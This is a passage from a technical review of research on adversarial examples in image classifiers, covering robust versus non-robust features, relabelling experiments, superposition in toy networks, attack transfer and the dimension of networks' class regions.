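| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the adversarially trained filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy of the network trained on robust features by at most two percentage points. New networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the filtered images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

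The same ordinary training produced a much more robust network when the images changed, which is good evidence that fragility depends on the data and not only on the training method. But the filter came from adversarial training, so the experiment does not offer a way to avoid adversarial training.

The gain also shrinks at larger limits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured about 19% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. Robust accuracy was 12.37% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, which is a harder test because it allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.87. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used the common limit of 8/255 and measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

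Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the filtered images. That is plausible, but it makes the brittle-features account harder to refute, because one can blame any disappointing result on an imperfect filter. The training method also affects robust accuracy. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained on the same filtered images, robust accuracy at the L2 limit was 20.76% with random crops, flips and colour changes, and 8.24% without them.

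### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

The second experiment reversed the first and aimed to create a training set in which *only* non-robust features help. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each training image, and ran PGD for 100 steps within an L2 limit of 0.5 to make the network output that class. They labeled each modified image with its target class, then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

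They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image received a random class. In the permuted version, each image received the class after its own in the list, so every training image labelled "dog" was a picture of a deer with a faint pattern added. A person who learned from these pictures would call deer "dogs" and would have no reason to label real dogs correctly.

Yet the new network classified 43.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly in the permuted version and 63.3% in the random version, where guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4% and 87.9%, respectively. Ordinary training on the original images gives 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet.

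The new network's accuracy on clean photographs means that the change that pushed a deer image towards "dog" contains something that ordinary photographs of dogs also contain. If the adversarial pattern were just a flaw in the first network's weights, the new network could still learn to associate it with "dog", because the two occur together throughout the new training set. But the pattern would not occur in clean photographs of dogs, so learning it would not help on the test.

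These results show that CIFAR-10 has patterns that help predict the labels of clean images, and that PGD can insert these patterns with a change of length 0.5. Networks can learn them even when the visible content of every training image points to another class. The results do not show that all adversarial examples work this way, or that brittle patterns account for 43.7 points of an ordinary network's accuracy. The visible content was misleading in the permuted set, but it agrees with the brittle patterns in the original training set.

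The random version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. Take a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and suppose an attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature no longer correlates with the labels, but the attack moves it slightly towards each new label, creating a small correlation that a network can learn from. In the permuted version, a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse a value of 1, so the robust feature is still associated with the wrong class.

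Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random version, it classified 23.5% of the clean test images correctly, so robust features may account for part of the 63.3% accuracy. After training on the permuted version, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% accuracy is the more reliable result.

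Other researchers have repeated the permuted test and found smaller effects. Nakkiran got 33.2% with a larger L2 limit of 2.5 and 23.7% with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9%. All three figures are well above 10%, so the basic finding holds up, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack and training setup.

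The same is true of Ilyas and colleagues' stronger claim that networks may prefer non-robust features to robust ones. Their network assigned 43.7% of the clean test images to the true class and only 16.2% to the shifted class, which the visible content had suggested during training. In Nakkiran's test with the L-infinity limit, the order was reversed, with 23.7% assigned to the true class and 40.4% to the shifted class.

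Different networks may learn the same brittle patterns, which could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the permuted images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

Nakkiran also points out that, by symmetry, an attacker who invisibly changed every training image, without touching the labels, could make a network give shifted labels 43.7% of the time.

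### A mismatch between the data and the norm

Ilyas and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a feature is brittle because of how the attacker's norm relates to the data. Two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\Sigma),\qquad \text{predicted label}=\operatorname{sgn}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

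If the coordinates are independent, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that hardly varies can therefore receive a very large weight.

Suppose the first coordinate has mean $\pm2$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $\pm0.1$ and standard deviation 0.05. Either coordinate alone predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time. The best classifier uses both, with weights 2 and 40, and is right 99.8% of the time. But an L2 change of 0.2, almost all of it in the second coordinate, lowers its accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would still be right 96.4% of the time after a change of the same size.

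A change of 0.2 in the second coordinate is four standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, measures changes in units of the data's spread. If the attacker were limited to 0.2 in this distance, the best classifier would still be right 99.6% of the time. The vulnerability therefore depends on the difference between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance used to limit the attacker.

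Ilyas and colleagues prove this for an attacker who pays a penalty of strength $C$ for larger changes. If the data have variance $\sigma_i$ in direction $i$ and there are $d$ directions, the attack raises the ordinary classifier's loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d .$$

For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all variances are equal, which makes the data's own distance proportional to the L2 norm. With $C=2$, the increase is 6 when both variances are 1, but 36.4 when they are 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total.

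Adversarial training in this model learns the true means but acts as if the data varied more than they do. For a slightly relaxed version of the problem and small enough limits, the covariance it learns is

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ decreases as the attacker's limit grows. In the two-coordinate example, $1/\lambda=0.1$ changes the weights from 2 and 40 to about 1.7 and 0.9. Clean accuracy drops from 99.8% to 98.0%, but accuracy under an L2 change of 0.2 rises from about 50% to 96.6%.

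The brittle-features account is therefore partly geometric. The same pattern can be robust under one norm and brittle under another, so a pattern is "non-robust" only relative to a given set of perturbations. This geometric effect can occur in just two dimensions, unlike concentration of measure, which requires many. Ilyas and colleagues reject concentration of measure as a full explanation because researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

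The training objective also affects which features a model learns. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that when robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial training shifts learning towards the robust ones. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that in one setting, ordinary training learns features that work on new data but are fragile, which rules out a lack of training examples as the cause there.

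### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any pattern that helps on clean images. He trained ten additional networks for the same task and changed the attack so that it pushed the target network $f$ towards the wrong class $t$ while keeping the ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, at the correct class $y$. The attack minimizes

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

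At an L-infinity limit of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of this attack's successful examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of PGD's. When Nakkiran repeated the permuted relabelling test with examples from this attack, the new network classified just 2.5% of clean test images correctly. It gave the shifted label for 75.9%, as a person would expect from the training labels.

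So almost every image has a nearby adversarial example that contains nothing useful for learning the target class. Removing every brittle pattern from the data might not eliminate this second kind of weakness.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which brittle patterns should not matter. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then made it fail on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Further training made it fit the wrong labels, which requires the output to change sharply between similar images. This matches the law of Bubeck and Sellke on fitting noisy labels.

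The online journal Distill published Nakkiran's work in August 2019 with five other comments and a reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They accept that adversarial examples can come from flaws in a model and say they never meant to blame the dataset alone. But they claim that repairing such flaws will not eliminate adversarial examples while useful, brittle features exist. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models and that training on them does not help a model classify ordinary images, which supports the link they draw between transfer and features that models share. The reply is fair, but it makes brittle features one cause among several and leaves open how much vulnerability each cause explains.

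Another comment, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the relabelling test may be a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, and that a network trained on pictures of clothing can learn to classify digits. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the test works across architectures. If it copies features instead, those features must be useful on clean images, or the new network would misclassify them.

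That answer supports the claim that the features are useful, but it does not explain why the first network responds to them so strongly. The overlapping directions proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* could also contribute to that response.

### Other training objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should be called useful. They tested whether networks can learn from these features without labels, using three methods: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion, which removes added noise. After each, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representations.

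Li, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy each set of CIFAR-10 images gave relative to the original images, using these three methods and ordinary training with labels, and took the lowest result as the set's score. Images with robust features scored 0.791, and those with non-robust features scored 0.307. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that only work for one way of training.

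The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Each non-robust image was a random picture with a faint change of at most 0.5 in L2 norm, and its visible content was unrelated to its label. A method that trains without labels is unlikely to represent the faint change, because the rest of the picture is much more prominent. The low score shows that such methods tend to miss brittle patterns, but those patterns may still predict the label.

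The attack results have a similar limitation. With perturbations limited to 4/255, an attack built on the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But a simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal features away from their original values, lowered it to 33.20%, so the poor transfer came partly from how the researchers built the contrastive attack.

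### Entangled features and separate flaws

Springer and colleagues argue that many brittle patterns are small parts of larger, robust ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A defence that removes brittle patterns from the data would work best if they were separate from the visible content, like a watermark on every picture of a dog.

In one experiment, networks were trained on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested on images from an adversarially trained filter, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should not exceed chance. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the permuted version of the relabelled images scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, where chance is 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where chance is about 11%.

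The ImageNet result is fairly strong, and the CIFAR-10 result is weak. Both depend on the filter removing the non-robust features from the test images, and Crawford and colleagues found that this kind of filter leaves some behind. But if Springer and colleagues are right, cleaning the data would also remove parts of the robust patterns, as in Gao and colleagues' example.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each kind of weakness occurs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the output changes as much as it does between clean images of the two classes, the attack has probably altered a shared feature. If it hardly changes, the attack has exploited what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one network.

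For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks at small perturbation limits, while most attacks at larger limits altered shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted both kinds of attack. Attacks on these networks did not mainly alter shared features until the limit reached about 32/255, four times the usual 8/255.

Bugs are also less stable when the image is altered. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still produced the attacker's chosen class. Among examples built not to transfer, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

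This supports treating bugs and brittle features as different weaknesses that may need different defences. But the measurement assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, so a useful pattern that only one network had learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets.

All of these experiments used images. The relabelling test would work the same way for a time-series classifier, with heart traces or sensor readings in place of photographs. A forecaster has no class labels to swap, but a researcher could alter each recorded past until one forecaster predicted a different, chosen future, then train a new forecaster to predict that future from the altered past.

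The comparison would need a control forecaster trained on the same pairs without the alterations. If the forecaster trained on the altered pairs had a clearly lower average displacement error (ADE) on untouched records than the control, the alterations would contain patterns that help predict real movement. If both did equally badly, the attack would more likely have exploited flaws in the original forecaster.

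## Experiments on networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The relabelling experiments showed that networks respond to faint patterns, but did not explain why these patterns can change the output so much. According to the superposition account, networks are this sensitive because their layers have too few dimensions to give each pattern its own perpendicular direction. A layer of 500 units has only 500 perpendicular directions, but a network that classifies photographs may benefit from detecting thousands of patterns, so their directions have to overlap.

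In this work, a feature is anything that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, whether or not the feature predicts a label.

### Three features on two axes

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features. It can give them directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The layer stores the feature values $x_1,x_2,x_3$ as the point $h=x_1v_1+x_2v_2+x_3v_3$. To read feature 1, the next layer takes the inner product $v_1\cdot h$. The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so the reading is $x_1-0.5x_2-0.5x_3$, where the last two terms are interference.

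If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the original values exactly. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers each at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

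*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn through training alone to store more features than they have dimensions. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing an extra feature helps lower the training loss but also causes interference, which raises the loss less when features are sparser.

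An attacker can exploit the interference between features by changing many of them slightly at once. Suppose 1,000 other features each have an inner product of +0.05 or −0.05 with a target feature, which is typical of random directions in 400 dimensions. Changing one of them by 0.02 alters the target's reading by only 0.001. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the inner product, the 1,000 contributions add up to 1.0, as if the target feature were fully present. Random signs would typically give about 0.03. The network can learn a threshold that filters out 0.03, but a threshold high enough to block 1.0 would also block the real feature.

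This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to weighted sums. Superposition adds a reason why a network would give weight to irrelevant inputs, which is that it has too few dimensions to set all those weights to zero. Elhage and colleagues note that the weights may remain even with unlimited data, because overlapping directions are the best a small network can do. In the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, more data would help.

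How much overlap helps an attack depends on the norm used to limit it. With an L-infinity limit of 0.02, overlap raises the largest possible change in the target's reading from 0.02 to 1.02. With an L2 limit, overlap multiplies the largest possible change by only $\sqrt{1+1000\times0.05^2}\approx1.9$. If $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the L2 factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$, so the squared error an attack can cause grows in proportion to $n/m$, the number of features per dimension.

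Elhage and colleagues measured something close to this. They limited each attack's L2 norm to 10% of the average input's and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and rebuilds them:

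$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if the network ignores it. The sum of all squared entries of $W$ therefore approximates the number of stored features, and dividing it by 20 estimates the number of features per dimension. The network does not classify inputs, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error.

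They first varied the sparsity of the data across 30 networks, from every feature always being active to each being active 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

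Sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are compared, so this experiment alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this bias should work against their result, because an attacker has fewer active paths through the rectifiers when fewer features are active.

The reverse experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the data fixed. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

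The experiments on ResNet18, a real image network, could test only whether adversarial training lowers superposition, because nobody knows the network's true features or how to change their overlap directly. These experiments used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each pattern of activations from a few of them. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. At a given number of directions per pattern (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately when ResNet18 had been adversarially trained with a larger L2 limit.

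Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for how the error could fall without a fall in superposition. One possibility is that adversarial training concentrates the activations in a few directions, which would make the activations easier to compress by any method, whether or not the features overlap less. Comparing the results with plain principal component analysis, which also compresses data but doesn't look for sparse features, would help to check this.

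PGD raised the number of active dictionary features in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The comparison did not include random noise, so part of the increase under PGD might be a response to unusual inputs in general.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) provides more direct counter-evidence. It tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, using simple networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on three image datasets. The direction of the effect depended on task difficulty and network size. In one-layer networks trained on MNIST, with 8 to 512 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the number of features that narrow networks represented and increased the number in wide ones. Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce the number of features a network represents, and the toy result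 does not generalise to every network.

### Predicting an attack from the layout of features

In a reconstruction task, it is unclear what the right answer is after an attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification task in which the right answer can be computed from the input. The input is $k$ groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, usually fewer than $k$, and then computes a score for each class. An attack counts only if it changes the network's output while the same group still has the largest sum.

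Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads the score of class $c$. The L2 attack that best raises the score of class $b$ relative to class $a$ is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a).$$

In these networks, the inputs for each class enter along roughly the same direction from which its score is read. The attack therefore changes the inputs of any class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_b-w_a)$, so it can also change the inputs of classes unrelated to $a$ or $b$.

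Stevinson and colleagues give two examples of networks that represent three classes in two dimensions. In both, $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, and the attack is from class 1 to class 2. If $w_3=(0.71,0.71)$, its inner product with $w_2-w_1$ is 0, so the attack does not change the inputs for class 3. If $w_3=(0.71,-0.71)$, the inner product is −1.41, and the inputs for class 3 change more than those for class 1 or class 2. Both networks use the same two dimensions, so knowing the number of dimensions is not enough to predict the attack.

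PGD attacks changed the input in nearly the direction the formula predicted, as measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of 0. In networks with a rectifier on their outputs, the similarities for the two larger sizes were also 0.96 and 0.92.

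This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. PGD follows gradients, so it should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap. The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions. The 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the output also altered the right answer. Robust accuracy fell as more classes shared each dimension. The table gives the results for an attack limit of 0.2.

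| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes probably also makes the task harder, because the gap between the two largest sums tends to shrink, but that can't explain most of the drop. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions. So superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, at least in this task.

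However, a network can be vulnerable without storing more features than it has dimensions. The 2025 version of the work includes a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. It uses sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, stored in perpendicular directions. PGD still fooled it with an L2 change of 0.17. An attack built by hand from waves of the same frequencies, without gradients, worked on one sum at a length of 0.22. Changing a single input number took 0.97. The weakness here lies in the calculation itself, which needs precise values of the waves.

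### A bottleneck in an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. The directions for the ten classes must overlap if this layer has two dimensions, but not if it has ten.

The overlap affected the form of the attacks. The researchers compared each attack's class-by-class pattern in the narrow layer with its pattern in the image, leaving out the original and target classes. At an attack limit of 2/255, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Two other architectures showed the same trend.

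Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. In an earlier version of the experiment, which trained only the narrow layer and froze the rest of the network, narrower layers made the classifier less robust relative to its clean accuracy.

Stevinson and colleagues argue from the steady accuracy under attack that the vulnerability is not a side effect of reduced capacity. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images did improve with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the steady accuracy under attack is also evidence against overlap between class directions as the main cause of this classifier's vulnerability, because giving every class its own dimension barely helped. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, and the experiment did not control that overlap.

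### Why attacks transfer between networks

Ilyas and colleagues explained the transfer of attacks between networks by brittle features that the networks share. Superposition suggests that the networks must also arrange their features similarly. An attack on one network relies on particular inner products between its feature vectors. If another network's layout is a rotation of the first, its inner products are the same, and so is the best attack. If the layout differs in other ways, contributions that added up in the first network may cancel in the second.

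Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that correlations in the data could produce such shared layouts. Networks tend to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, which leaves fewer workable arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data for the largest-sum task, with seven classes in two dimensions:

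| Training data | Similarity of layouts | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.23 | 18% |
| Features linked in pairs | 0.47 | 32% |
| Neighbouring classes active together | 0.88 | 94% |

The 2026 revision reports transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98%, so the pattern is the same but steeper.

When the features are independent, most attacks do not transfer between networks, even though all the networks solve the same task with the same features, the group sums. Shared features are therefore not enough to make attacks transfer in this setting. This result also suggests a different reading of the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues found. An attack that works on only one network might exploit how that network arranges features that all the networks have.

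The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of layout, because when neighbouring classes are active together, their sums may also be closer, which would make any attack more likely to succeed on any network. Image classifiers also did not always share a layout. When the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 100%, and the class directions were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied with the random starting weights. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had placed easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. For trajectory predictors, the explanation implies that attacks should transfer best between models whose training produced similar layouts. Researchers could measure this similarity alongside the transfer rate.

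### Which features adversarial training drops

If adversarial training reduces superposition, it has to drop or shrink some features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that it drops the non-robust ones. He used Gorton and Lewis's network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but chose 30 features at random in advance, multiplied them by 6.0 and called them robust. He multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust.

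After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. An ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two highest levels, so limited capacity cannot be the whole reason. Elimadi also found that the dropped features had positive total interference with the others, while the retained ones had negative interference, which a rectifier can remove.

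The data make this exact match likely. At a sparsity of 0.90, an average input contains about 3 active strong features, each with a value of about 5.7, and 7 weak ones, each with a value of about 0.19. The attack can be up to 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.94, while all the weak features together have a length of only about 0.50. The attacker can therefore overwrite the entire weak part of an input but cannot remove even one active strong feature, so a network trained against such attacks has little to gain from storing the weak features.

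Elimadi set the two amplitudes by hand and notes that the network can be sensitive to their ratio. He also chose the sparsity levels, between 0.78 and 0.90, from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. At sparsity 0.70 and below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them. The work comes from a single independent researcher, and the exact figure of 70 needs replication with other amplitudes and smaller attacks.

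"Non-robust" also has a weaker sense here than in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, whose non-robust features predict a label. Elimadi's weak features are merely small, and there is no label for them to predict. The result does support a plausible sequence in which adversarial training drops easily disturbed features and the remaining ones then overlap less. But the wide MNIST networks gained features under adversarial training, so this sequence is not universal.

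### Between the feature and geometry accounts

In the superposition account, a network's sensitivity comes from features that are useful to learn, as in the brittle-features account, and many small effects add up in a space of limited size, as in the geometric account. But here the crowded space is inside the network, so a network with enough room for its features could avoid interference. The concentration theorems, by contrast, apply to every classifier of the same data.

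This account also differs from the brittle-features account on what an attack contains. In the largest-sum task, an attack may mainly alter inputs that belong to neither the original class nor the target. If attacks on photographs worked only this way, it would be hard to explain how a network trained on deer images altered towards "dog" could learn to recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the altered images contain interfering combinations of patterns that are useful in themselves. Researchers could test this reply well on the toy networks, because they know every feature. They could relabel attacked inputs with the target class, train a new network on them and see which features it learned.

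The most important prediction for defences is that a network with more dimensions for its features should be harder to attack after ordinary training. This holds in the toy networks, but using ten dimensions instead of two raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's robustness by only 2.3 percentage points. Widening a whole network would be a fuller test, but a gain would not show that superposition was the cause, because Bubeck and Sellke's law also links robustness to size. A decisive experiment would have to reduce the overlap among a trained image network's features without changing its size, data or accuracy, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for this.

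## Measurements of trained image networks and the limits of adversarial training

Nobody can yet list the features inside a trained image network, but its answer to any given image is easy to check. Salvatore and colleagues used such answers to estimate how much of image space a network accepts as, say, "cat". They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with a probability above a threshold $p_0$:

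$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}.$$

$D$ is the number of values in an image, and the threshold $p_0$ is 0.9. This is high for adversarially trained networks, which usually give the right class of a test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

### Counting the dimensions of "cat"

To find a member of the "cat" set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat", move the image a step along it and clip any value that leaves the valid range. They repeat these steps until the network gives "cat" a probability above 90%. The procedure resembles PGD without a limit on the size of the change. They run it again from new noise to collect up to a million samples.

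They estimate the dimension of these samples in two ways. For the participation ratio, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ be the variances of the samples along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Then

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is $D$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

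The other estimate infers the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the distance to the second neighbour is more than $m$ times the distance to the first with probability $m^{-d}$. The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2 on a line but about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

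The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

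The result also holds for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose similarity to a caption reached 0.6, about twice the similarity between a real photograph of a cat and the caption "an image of a cat". The participation ratio was over 135,000, and it was just as high when the caption was a string of random letters as when it was "a photo of a bedroom".

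Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that it causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set nearly fills image space, any photograph of a dog lies close to some image in that set.

They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and the search had to move further from the noise to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, though a few of their classes had lower ratios. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and the search turned noise into recognisable animals. In nearly all other cases, the samples still looked like noise to a person. The main trends also appeared on ImageNet.

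### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The correlation fits the geometric account, but the lower dimension could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Nobody trained these 18 networks to have low-dimensional sets. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, so the search has to produce large, visible structure before the network becomes confident. Images with such structure probably vary in fewer directions than noise does, which would explain the lower dimension.

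The inference is weaker still because the search started from noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network classifies noise as "cat" after a tiny change, the sample is still mostly noise, and a set of such samples keeps the dimension of noise. A high ratio is therefore partly a result of the short distance the search had to travel, which is what the dimension is supposed to explain. A search that started from photographs would probably have produced slightly altered photographs, with a much lower ratio for the same network. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from photographs and found distances only slightly shorter than from noise, but they do not report the dimension of those samples.

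The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes only photographs in a dataset, whereas the network's figure describes every image it accepts as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings, in false colours and through static, so the set of images they recognise as cats must have more dimensions than the set of photographs. The mismatch between people and the network is still real, because no person would confidently call noise a cat.

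To support a causal link, Salvatore and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the accepted set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

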